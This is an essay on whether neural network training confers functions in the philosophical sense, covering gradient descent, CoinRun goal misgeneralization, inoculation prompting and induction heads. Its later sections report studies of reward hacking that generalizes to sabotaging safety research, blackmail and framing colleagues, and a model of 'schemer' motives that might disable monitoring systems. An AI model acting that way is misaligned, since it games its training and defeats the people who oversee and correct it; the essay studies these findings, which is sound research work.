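Wright's clauses seem to hold for the ear weight. It is high because a high value makes the score right for cats with pointed ears, and the score is right as a consequence of the weight being high. The clauses don't hold for the collar weight, which stayed at 0.5 because it made no difference. So not everything that remains after training is there because of what it does.

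### Does selection need rivals?

Satisfying Wright's clauses is not enough for a selected-effects theory, since Boorse's leaking hose satisfies them too. The worked step obviously lacks a rival network. Only one network existed at any time, and the algorithm calculated the direction of improvement without trying an alternative.

A blog post called *Optimisation* lists gradient descent among selective processes, and one of its readers objects: "There's no pool of candidates, no acceptance / rejection, no competition, really." The reader is right about rejection. With a learning rate of 1.5, the ear weight would have jumped from 0.2 to 2.6 and the loss would have risen from 0.64 to 2.56. The basic rule would have kept this change, because it includes no test of whether the last step reduced the loss. Each step is based on a forecast, as the first handle was, but the algorithm, unlike the handle's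 maker, has no beliefs.

Millikan's definition compares things that had a feature with things that lacked it, so it needs actual cases. This is a problem for the reply that gradient descent selects among all the small steps it could have taken, because the steps it didn't take are only possibilities. Copying is less of a problem, since each new weight depends on the previous one in roughly the way that her notion of a copy requires.

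*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) argues that selection doesn't require a population. Arthur borrows an example from Richard Dawkins and Karen Neander, a combination lock with 23 wheels of letters and one correct phrase. Someone who spun every wheel once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to find the phrase. If each wheel stopped when it reached its correct letter, the search would take about ten minutes. Useful changes accumulate even though there is only one lock and it has no offspring.

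Arthur argues that cumulative selection needs features that vary randomly, states that differ in how long they last, and enough continuity for one change to build on another. He thinks training qualifies because the algorithm uses a random sample of the data at each step, weights far from their best values change faster than those close to them, and the learning rate keeps each change small. He concedes that the variation isn't purely random, but replies that the same is true of selective breeding. His conditions exclude the sorting of pebbles on a beach, because sorting them generates no new variation.

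Arthur's account of how complicated things can arise is useful, but he doesn't offer it as a theory of function, and it would make a poor one. Under his conditions, selection may have acted on the Earth's reflectivity. He also identifies an adaptation by how much it helps a state to last, and in the worked example nothing lasts better than the idle collar weight, whose gradient is exactly zero.

### The same step with rivals

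Some engineers do train networks with a population. In an evolution strategy, they make many variants by adding random noise to the weights, score each one, and shift the central weights towards the variants that scored better. In a simplified version using the same photograph, two variants have ear weights of 0.1 and 0.3 and losses of 0.81 and 0.49. Dividing the difference in loss, −0.32, by the difference in weight, 0.2, gives −1.6. This is the same gradient as before, so the same learning rate again moves the central weight to 0.36.

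Two identical networks now have different histories, one with rivals and one without. A historical theory can treat identical things differently, but it should explain why this difference matters. The rivals were used only to measure the slope. Neither survived, and neither had the weight of 0.36 that replaced them. In both histories, the network has its new weight because a higher value lowers the loss.

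Real evolution strategies usually match gradient descent less closely than this, because they scatter their variants widely and so respond to the loss over a whole region, not just to its slope at one point. A reader of *Optimisation* cites a study in which language models trained with evolution strategies behaved differently from models trained by gradient descent.

Mathematicians have also compared gradient descent with selection in living populations. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) sets out Fisher's idea that a population adapts at a rate proportional to its genetic variation. When the variation is small, selection moves the population's average in the direction of a gradient, by the gradient multiplied by the variance. The learning rate in gradient descent therefore corresponds to the variance. For example, with a variance of 0.1, a loss gradient of −1.6 would raise an average ear weight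 by 0.16.

A single network is a population of one, which has no variance, and *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) notes that there is no selection without variation. A population of clones would stop changing, but a single network keeps changing because engineers set its learning rate by hand. *Direct From Darwin* claims that many training methods become true simulations of Darwinian evolution, but only with a specific kind of added noise. The mathematics shows that training and evolution can follow the same path, but not that training a single network involves a population of varying individuals.

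Reinforcement learning comes closer to trial and error, because the network produces its outputs before anyone scores them. In the group method that Wei and colleagues used, several responses to one prompt are actual rivals. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, so one response can gain only if others lose. A disposition to give a certain kind of answer therefore meets the conditions for having a function under most selected-effects theories. But training still updates the weights by a calculated gradient, so the network's parts still lack rivals.

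### Competition for the remaining error

Garson's theory also requires the rivals to affect one another's prospects. The weights do, because they share an error, and a weight that removes some of it leaves less for the others to remove. Suppose that both weights start at 0 and the photograph shows a cat with pointed ears and a collar. Both weights rise and settle at 0.5. If the ear weight had started at 1, the score would have been correct from the beginning, and the collar weight would never have moved.

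In the brain, however, the losing synapse disappears, while a losing weight keeps its value. Weight decay, a common addition to training, changes this by shrinking every weight slightly at each step, whatever the weight does. In the example of the first photograph, the collar weight starts at 0.5 and there is no collar in the picture. If each step also removes 1% of each weight, the collar weight falls to about 0.18 after 100 steps and below 0.004 after 500. The ear weight settles at about 0.95, where the push from the loss replaces what decay removes.

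With weight decay, it is much closer to true that the weights that remain are there because of what they do. If the ear weight stopped lowering the loss, it would shrink. This closely resembles the competition among synapses, and it also accounts well for recency, because a weight that was useful only early in training doesn't keep its size indefinitely. Garson offers his theory only for biological functions, though, so applying it to weights extends it.

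Even without decay, training preserves an ability only as long as forgetting it would raise the loss on the current examples. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, describes how a network that learns one task and then trains only on another rapidly loses its ability at the first. If engineers mix examples of the old task into the new training, the network keeps both abilities, so it doesn't forget the first task for lack of capacity.

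Training also nearly satisfies the theory that treats regulation as selection, since the algorithm adjusts each weight according to its effect on the loss, a standard the engineers chose. But the algorithm isn't part of the network, and it stops when training ends.

Trained weights can also have what Millikan calls derived functions, as a chameleon's new skin pattern does. People wrote the training algorithm to lower the loss, and the weights it produces can derive their function from the algorithm's. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes a chain in which evolution optimised the human, the human optimised gradient descent, and gradient descent optimised the language model.

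On most of these theories, training can create functions, though by different routes. The exceptions are Neander's, on which only natural selection creates functions, and Millikan's, if we insist on direct functions for weights that never had a rival. The disagreement is partly about the word "function". Everyone can accept that the ear weight rose because of its effect on the loss, and an explanation by purpose relies on this fact.

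### Leftovers, doubles and copies

Even if training creates functions, a given part of the network may not have one. Without weight decay, for example, the collar weight may keep its random starting value throughout training. We can't detect this from the gradient alone, because the gradient is zero both for a weight that has no effect on the loss and for one already at its best value. To tell these apart, we have to change the weight and see whether the loss changes.

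Other effects are by-products. The higher ear weight also raises the score for an Alsatian, but if the training photographs included no dogs, this effect did not help raise the weight. Training selected for recognising cats by their ears, which also produced the high scores for dogs. Biologists often find leftovers and by-products in organisms, and these don't show that selection never happened.

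One reader of *Optimisation* suggests that training mostly strengthens useful circuits already present in the random starting weights. This would make training resemble the immune system, which Garson counts as another selection process. The body makes a vast number of antibodies of different shapes, and those that meet a matching invader multiply. If a network started with many rival circuits, those circuits would be the population that selection acts on. Another reader thinks the suggestion is false, and neither offers much evidence.

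Random starting weights also raise the problem of chance duplicates. Suppose each of the tiny network's two weights can take one of eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. About one network in 121 will start with the pair of weights that training would have produced. Its ear weight, like Swampman's heart, works as well as the original but has no history of selection. The ear weight therefore isn't for recognising cats on a selected-effects theory, though it can be on a causal-role theory.

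Such a coincidence is too unlikely to matter for a network with billions of weights. In the small case, though, the lucky network can still acquire functions. If engineers train it with weight decay, the decay will start to shrink the ear weight, but the gradient of the loss will keep it high. From then on, the weight is high partly because of what it does, even though it was initially high by luck.

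A copy of a trained network differs from a chance duplicate, even if all their weights match, because the effects of earlier weights during training help to explain the copy's weights but not the duplicate's. When a company installs a model on a thousand computers, none of those copies has been through training. But their weights come from the original, so if training had given the original a lower ear weight, the copies would have a lower one too. They inherit their functions much as a newborn's heart does.

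### Imitating people who had purposes

The label in the cat example depended on the animal, but in pretraining the correct answer is just the next word of a text that somebody wrote. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the network estimates a probability for every possible next word, and training raises the probability of the actual word and lowers the others. They think it is "less clear" that language models undergo the relevant kind of selection than that they learn, though on some theories learning is enough to create functions.

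This training favours prediction. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that probable continuations are often sensible and true, but that pretraining penalises a continuation only for being unlikely given the preceding words, not for being false. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) similarly finds it hard to identify any function in pretraining that concerns things in the world, since the task is only to supply missing words.

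Suppose the training text includes a charity's letter that ends "Without your help, these children will go hungry." The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the actual next word. If the network assigns "hungry" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30, and if training raises the probability to 0.2, the loss falls to 1.61. The loss does not depend on how much money the letter raised.

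After enough training of this kind, the network may write a moving appeal of its own. The appeal is suited to persuading because it resembles persuasive letters by people who wanted donations. But nobody read the network's predictions during pretraining, so they persuaded no one, and persuasion that never occurred can't have helped produce the weights. Pretraining therefore didn't select the network *for* persuading.

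The words themselves may also have been selected for their effects. Charities reuse phrases that bring in money, so a phrase may be common in the training text because it persuaded earlier readers. If so, its success helps explain why the network produces it. On Millikan's theory, the phrase may well have the function of persuading, and keep it when a network copies it. But that function comes from the phrase's past effects on human readers. A photocopier doesn't acquire the function of raising money by copying a fundraising letter, and the part of the network that produces the phrase doesn't necessarily acquire the function of persuading.

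Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training on prediction can select for more than word statistics, because keeping track of the world may be the best way to predict what people write about it. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board. Researchers could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%, and when they altered that activity, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. If tracking the board improved the predictions, training could have favoured the weights responsible for it.

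This is plausible, and it may apply to persuasion too. A network that tracks what persuades readers should be better at predicting the next line of an appeal. But it is possible to track what persuades people without trying to persuade them, as a historian of propaganda does.

There is also a limit on what the network can track. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a theory of this kind to word embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words, and concludes that they describe the contexts in which the words appear. This seems right for such a simple system, since its training tests only contexts. But there is direct evidence that Othello-GPT tracks more than contexts.

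Later training can change which effect of a network's writing counts as its function. If a company rewards responses for getting people to donate, the network's persuasive writing can acquire the function of persuading, even if pretraining had already made the same wording likely.

Companies more often reward responses that people rate highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the usual procedure, in which raters rank several responses by standards such as honesty and helpfulness, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and the language model is trained with those predictions as its reward. They conclude that a model trained this way acquires the function of producing factually correct statements, and that it fails at this function when it produces a false one.

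They also suggest that a prompt with a few worked examples can give a model a similar function for the length of a conversation. No weights change and nothing persists after the conversation, so this function can't be a selected effect of that model's training. If the model has such a function, it probably comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

The claim about ratings is stronger, because the reward changes the weights and raters try to check the facts. But the reward depends on the predicted ranking rather than on the facts. A false statement that the raters believed would have received as much reward as a true one, and a true statement that they doubted would have received less. Where the raters were always right, rewarding truth and rewarding what seemed true to them would have produced the same rewards.

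## What was selected for when two effects always went together in training?

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether selection can favour one of two properties that always occur together. Their best-known example is a frog.

A frog flicks out its tongue when something small and dark moves across its field of view. Cells in its visual system respond to such things. In a pond, most of them are flies or other edible insects, so frogs with these cells ate well and left more offspring. But a frog in a laboratory will also snap at a lead pellet that someone rolls past it. The cells' response to the pellet is an error if their function is to detect food, but it is correct if their function is to detect small, dark, moving things.

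Jerry Fodor argued in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that natural selection can't settle whether frogs were selected for snapping at flies or for snapping at small dark things, as long as all the small dark things that move are flies. A frog that snaps at one also snaps at the other, and it has the same number of offspring under either description. In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), he and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini applied the argument to natural selection in general. They argued that a breeder can care about one of two traits that always occur together, but natural selection can't favour one over the other because it has no mind.

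Sober's distinction between selection for and selection of partly answers this question. Being a fly made no difference as such, since a beetle would have fed the frog just as well. Being food mattered, because frogs that swallowed pellets would have starved. But being small, dark and moving also mattered, because it triggered the cells, and without their response the frog would not have eaten. Being food and being small, dark and moving both helped the frogs reproduce, at different stages, so neither can be singled out as the cause.

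Neander picks the earlier stage, because the cells responded only to small, dark, moving things, while other parts of the frog did the catching and digesting. A frog's eyes are working properly when it snaps at a pellet, but they may well be faulty if it ignores a passing fly. Millikan picks the later stage, because she looks at the parts that use the signal. The tongue and stomach helped earlier frogs only when the signal coincided with food, so on her view the signal is supposed to indicate food and is false when a pellet triggers it. David Papineau thinks the question has a definite answer only for creatures with separate beliefs and desires. A desire is for whatever result selection favoured it for producing, and a belief is true if acting on it would bring that result about. Frogs probably don't have separate beliefs and desires, so on his view there may be no fact about which description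 is right.

Neander and Millikan agree about how the frogs evolved but disagree about which link in the causal chain gives the signal its meaning. An explanation of why the cells exist can cite both links. As Garson notes, selection can favour a trait for more than one feature, and the trait then has more than one function.

### A coin at the end of the level

Computer scientists test trained agents with a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, describes the aim of every level as collecting a single coin, which lies at the far right. Touching the coin earns the only reward and ends the level.

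In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

An agent may pick up a moved coin by accident, because the coin often lies on its way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment to promote their company's own training method. In *CoinRun* (2023), they report that the ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a program that made random moves to the right got it in 55.50%. They attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill with obstacles. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so the coin may have had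 some influence.

In training, running right had also always meant running towards a wall. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The system also has a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the part that acts. Its estimates were highest at the wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was present. The two parts were trained on the same levels but came to depend on different features, neither of which was the coin.

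A network with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose it has to predict the reward, and the correct answer at the end of every training level is 1. The coin is small, so its input is 1. The wall is large, so its input is 3:

score = w₁ × 1 + w₂ × 3

If both weights start at 0, each step raises the wall weight three times as much as the coin weight, because the gradient is proportional to the input. With small steps, the weights settle at 0.1 for the coin and 0.3 for the wall, and the wall supplies 0.9 of the score. Weights of 1 for the coin and 0 for the wall would have given the same score on every training level, also with zero loss, so the two solutions can't be distinguished by their loss.

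Now suppose the coin is missing from the end of one level in fifty, where the correct answer is 0. Only the weights 1 and 0 give the correct answer on both kinds of level, so training moves towards them. If levels without the coin are even rarer, training takes longer but reaches the same weights.

The CoinRun agents behaved in much the same way. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it wherever it was, and randomizing more levels helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough. Agents trained in a maze game, where they learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, responded less readily. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agents kept relying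 on the location until the region was quite large.

"The agent was trained to get the coin" correctly describes both what the designers wanted and what was rewarded, because running to the end of a level without a coin would have earned nothing. Running right was rewarded because it led to the coin, so on a selected-effects theory getting the coin is a function of that behaviour. But it doesn't follow that anything in the network responds to coins. Every rewarded run reached both the coin and the right-hand end, so the training record fits an agent that tracks either. When such an agent runs past a moved coin, it is like the frog with the pellet. Its behaviour has failed by Millikan's standard, but by Neander's the part that steers it to the right may be working perfectly.

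### Same answers, different prompts

In CoinRun, experimenters separated two properties by moving the coin. In 2025, researchers found that they could keep a language model's training answers the same and still influence which of two properties it learned.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on solutions to short maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples.) The model then used both Spanish and capitals in answers to unrelated questions. The researchers trained another copy on the same solutions, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each one. Without the instruction, this copy answered unrelated questions in English, though still often in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish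 and almost never used capitals. The technique is called inoculation prompting because it exposes the model to a request for the unwanted trait during training.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. A model instructed that it always speaks Spanish already gives Spanish words a high probability, so they add little to the loss and barely change the weights. The capitals are still unexpected, so training changes the weights to produce them. Similarly, when the ear weight in the cat example started at 1, the collar weight never changed because no error remained.

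Another of their experiments supports this. They first taught a smaller model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capital letters when told "You are Alice". "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did. "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals, which the explanation doesn't account for.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used a case closer to the frog's. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using examples in which every review that mentioned the ambiance had a score of 3 or 4 and every other review had 2 or less. In the test, reviews that mentioned the ambiance had the lower scores, so a model that had learned to rely on mentions of ambiance would do badly. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews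 that mentioned the ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading examples. Instructions that named an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, were much less effective.

The method is sensitive to wording. In another of their experiments, the training answers always agreed with the user, who was always right. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's tendency to agree with mistaken users, but it was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave".

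### Cheating with permission

All of these experiments used ready-made answers. A model trained by reinforcement learning writes its own answers and may discover reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting a fault in the scoring. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which models that learned to reward hack on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research. In that study, a prompt describing the hacking as acceptable prevented the unrelated misbehavior.

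Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat, for instance by ending the program before any test could run. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. They were also more likely to misbehave in other scenarios, including two where they could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Other copies were trained with an added line saying that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". These cheated too, but otherwise misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny mention a replication on other models that found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

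Nothing in this training rewarded blackmail, so no part of the model is for blackmail. Training may have strengthened a general willingness to do wrong because that willingness made cheating more likely, and the willingness may also have produced the blackmail. If so, training selected for the willingness, and the blackmail was a by-product, like the heart's thud. When the prompt allowed cheating, this willingness would have done little to make cheating more likely, so training would have strengthened it less. This explanation fits the results and resembles the one Tan and colleagues gave for fine-tuning, but neither study tracked such a willingness during reinforcement learning.

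Inoculation can still leave the unwanted trait in the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code, among other things, with inoculation prompts. The models seemed harmless in standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one from training, even if its meaning was the opposite. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), an invented word marked the unwanted examples, and a sentence containing that word often brought out the bad behaviour even when the sentence was negated. Wanted traits can also become conditional, according to research described in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026).

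These models seem to have learned something closer to "do this after a prompt of that sort" than to "do this" or "don't do this". But it is hard to tell from a prompt's text whether it is of that sort. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by their wording and meaning, and by the internal activity they produced in the model. Similarity in internal activity better predicted which prompts would bring the behaviour back. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that researchers may be able to learn from a model's internal activity which situations it treats as alike, information that a log of prompts and rewards doesn't contain.

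### Motives that earn the same reward

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model (2025) extends the problem from what a network responds to, to what drives its behaviour. It treats training as selection among "cognitive patterns", and asks which patterns would do most, through the actions they cause, to ensure their own place in the finished model. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post, describes three possibilities:

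- A fitness-seeker aims at reward, or at lasting into the finished model, for its own sake.
- A schemer aims at lasting because this would give it the power to pursue some other long-term aim.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower aims that paid off in training, such as making tests pass and flattering the user.

Whether any of these would be a goal in the full sense is a separate question. All three would exploit a faulty test if doing so raised the reward, so a developer who saw only the training behaviour couldn't tell them apart. They could behave very differently later: a schemer might disable the systems that monitor it, whereas a kludge, according to the post, probably wouldn't pursue strategies unlike anything in its training.

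The argument shows that equal rewards can't favour one of these patterns over another, but not that the three are equally likely. A schemer could match a kludge's score only if it could work out what training rewards. Training also can't strengthen a pattern that never arises, just as a rat can't learn a behaviour it never tries. The post says that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives, and that this might matter more than anything the model includes.

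Where rewards are equal, something else has to explain what agents learn to pursue. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whatever is easier to learn, perhaps because it depends on simpler features or comes up more often. In one of their games, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, but when they were plentiful, the agents collected all of them before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. This fits the idea, since keys come up more often than rewards. But it is hard to predict what will be easier for a network to learn. In another game, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, and few people would have predicted from the training alone that they would follow colour rather than shape.

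Earlier training also matters, as the experiment with Bob and Alice showed, and Jose and Stastny tried to use it deliberately. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended this view in debate, but after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents. Its average score over ten measures of misbehaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. What a model says about a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from being rewarded for it. Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did work as intended, and the models that learned to cheat adopted those views. Jose and Stastny suggest that it is easier to create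 a new association than to override an old one.

The order of training can also matter. Dubiński and colleagues trained models first on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the coding examples. The later training seems to have changed the models' behaviour mainly in situations similar to the conversation examples.

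### What a record can settle

We can use a complete training record to establish what earned the reward, for example that touching the coin did and that blackmail never came up. We can also check whether two properties ever occurred separately. If the coin was away from its usual place in 2% of levels, we can look up what happened in those levels and whether the agent's behaviour changed afterwards. If the two properties always occurred together, we can't learn from the record which one the network was using, so we need a test that separates them.

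Such a test is also evidence about the past. If an agent ignores a moved coin when tested with the weights it had at the end of training, then responding to the coin probably did not earn its rewards late in training. It may have responded to the coin earlier and then stopped. Testing saved copies of the weights from different stages could show whether it did.

Each test separates only the properties that someone thought to vary. The permeable wall showed that the agent wasn't running *to the wall*. But the agent always started at the far left, so running right also took it away from its starting point. To separate the two, someone would have to start it on the right.

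## How can one find out what a part of a network is for?

Experimenters moved the coin to find out what the CoinRun agents ran towards. A part inside a network is harder to study, because researchers have to find it, work out what it does, and then ask whether it is there because it does that. The induction head, a small unit that helps language models continue repeated sequences, is one of the few parts for which researchers have tried all three steps.

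### What an induction head computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, though we can treat them all as words here. The model keeps a list of numbers for each word. Units called attention heads, arranged in layers, copy information from the lists of earlier words to those of later ones. Each head divides its attention among the words so far, in shares that add up to 1.

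Suppose a story introduces a character called Zorvik Pell, a name that appears nowhere in the training text. The model can't predict the first "Pell", but when "Zorvik" appears again, "Pell" is a good guess. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads produce this guess together:

1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" adds to each word's list a record of the word before it. The list for "Pell" now records that "Zorvik" came before it.
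2. At the second "Zorvik", the induction head, in a later layer, searches for an earlier word that came after "Zorvik". It finds "Pell".
3. It copies "Pell" forward, which makes "Pell" more probable as the next word.

The only information a head can use about a word is what is in that word's list. Without the first step, nothing in the list for "Pell" would connect it with "Zorvik", so ordinary single-layer models never form induction heads.

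To find these heads, researchers give the model a series of *s* random words and then repeat it, so that knowledge of language doesn't help. They score each head by its average attention to the right place:

score = (1/(s − 1)) × Σ A(s + i, i + 1), for i from 1 to s − 1

Here A(s + i, i + 1) is the share of attention that the head, at the second occurrence of word i, gives to the word that followed the first occurrence. A perfect head scores 1. Olsson and colleagues also require the head to raise the probability of the word it attends to. This definition classifies a head as an induction head by what it does, regardless of how it came to do it.

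### Removing the heads

Models usually predict words late in a text better than early ones, because they have more preceding text to use. Olsson and colleagues call this in-context learning and measure it as the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this improvement. They regarded their results for small models with other kinds of layers as only suggestive, and they didn't remove heads from their largest models.

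Later researchers did the same with larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted artificial sequences no better than chance without their induction heads. A model with 3 billion weights still beat chance without these heads, but did much worse than it had with them. Removing an equal number of other heads made little difference, so the decline wasn't simply due to having fewer heads.

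How much the heads matter depends on the task. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models without these heads paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. A second kind of induction head, which copies whole words or phrases by meaning, still worked.

These experiments are good evidence of the heads' causal-role function, what they contribute to the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show that the model gained its ability because the heads formed. They also don't show why the heads formed. Similarly, polishing the scratch off the teapot might leave the owner unable to tell her pot from her neighbour's, but the scratch would still have begun as an accident.

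### Evidence from training

To show that induction heads exist because they continue repeated sequences, we need evidence about how training produced them. Researchers can use several tests:

1. Save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and see when the heads appear and what the loss does at that time.
2. Train a new network on altered data, or with an altered loss, so that continuing repeated sequences no longer pays.
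3. Train another network with an equally large alteration that doesn't affect this payoff.
4. Keep the payoff for other things the heads may help with, and see whether that is enough to produce them.

Olsson and colleagues carried out the first test. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve, which otherwise flattened steadily, had a visible bump.

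The changes in particular predictions also fit what an induction head would do. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and an induction head would predict "Dursley" again.

This is only a correlation, and other changes in the same period could have caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the network so that a head's attention to each word could depend on a mixture of that word and the one before it, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, in-context learning developed even in one-layer models, and earlier than before in deeper ones.

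This supports the claim that induction heads improve prediction, but Wright's analysis also requires the heads to be there *because* they improve it. To test that, one has to remove the benefit.

### Taking away the benefit

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did this with models of about a billion weights in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They left a word out of the loss if it had already followed the same word earlier in the text. For example, if "Zorvik Pell" appeared twice, predicting the second "Pell" correctly would not lower the loss. The rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens.

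In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a score above 0.8 at some point in training. In the altered model, only one did. To check that this wasn't just the effect of learning from fewer words, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model that left out the same number of words at random. After 5,000 steps, the models repeated random sequences with these accuracies:

| Words left out of the loss | Accuracy |
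|---|---|
| None | 93.7% |
| Chosen at random | 93.5% |
| Those that copying would predict | 13.3% |

This is strong evidence that training normally produces induction heads because of what copying does to the loss. The main results come from one run of each kind, though two further runs showed similar trends. Şahin and colleagues also cite Wang and Murfet (2026), who could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction in a much smaller model by changing how much particular tokens counted.

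However, the altered loss also penalises copying. Exact copying is wrong at every position that still counts, because the rule excludes all the positions where it would be right. If the story continues "Zorvik smiled", for example, that pair is new, so it counts, and a head that copies "Pell" after "Zorvik" raises the loss. The network may therefore have few induction heads because training penalised copying, not merely because it stopped rewarding it. Either way, the heads depend on their effect on the loss. To separate these explanations, researchers could also exclude the positions where copying would give the wrong word, so that copying neither helped nor hurt.

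### By-products and leftovers

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, including more abstract kinds. A model that reads "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the text. Şahin and colleagues tested their models on 34 tasks of this sort. When the examples never contained the right answer, the altered model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. (Where the examples could contain it, the figures were 19.5% and 20.6%.)

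So the ability to do abstract tasks can develop with few induction heads, even though the two normally appear together. The altered training still rewarded whatever helped with these tasks, but this wasn't enough to produce the usual number of strong induction heads. If induction heads in ordinary models help with abstract tasks, that help is probably a by-product of copying, not the reason the heads formed. However, the models scored poorly on many of the tasks, and larger models might behave differently.

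*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) tests whether induction heads are themselves by-products of something else. In a minimal two-layer network, 19 numbers were enough to describe what training changed. Three of them grew large and together formed an induction head as the loss fell. When the researchers let only these three change, the head formed slightly sooner, so in this very simple case it didn't depend on anything else the network was learning.

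Part of an induction head may also be left over from the random starting weights. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer from a partly trained model, which included information about previous words, and inserted it into an untrained copy. The highest induction score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most later ranked among the top five in the trained model. These heads already tended slightly to attend to the right position, and training seems to have strengthened that tendency. Natural selection also starts from whatever variation exists. The initial tendency has no selected function, but what training added does, if training counts as selection.

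### The same head at different times

Even if induction heads in general exist because they copy, a particular head may have a different history. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed individual heads through about ten checkpoints in each of three models. The induction ability appeared early and remained, but the heads responsible for it changed. Some heads passed the test when the ability first appeared, some at the end of training, and only about a third of all these heads passed both times.

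In one model, Pythia 1B, removing three of the early heads lowered accuracy on repeated sequences by 10.2 percentage points when the model had just learned to continue them. By the end of training, removing these heads did no harm, and they had come to direct most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. Like the cave fish's cyst, they no longer did what had once made them useful. On a theory that counts only recent selection, continuing repeated sequences is no longer their function.

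A head in another model, OLMoE, also stopped showing the induction pattern, but removing the head at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. It had switched to finding earlier occurrences of the current word, which is another step in induction. A researcher who looked only at its attention pattern would have wrongly concluded that it no longer contributed to induction.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a case in which the head stays much the same but the process around it changes. They showed a small network two labeled handwritten characters and trained it to label a third, which was of the same type as one of the first two. Each type of character kept its label throughout training, so the network could either read the label from the examples or memorize it.

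They swapped the labels of the two examples to find out which it did. Early in training, the network mostly followed the swapped labels. Later, it picked out the label it had learned for that type of character, regardless of which example that label was next to. The induction heads in the second layer hardly changed during this shift. They kept copying a label from the examples, but changes in the first layer altered which label they copied.

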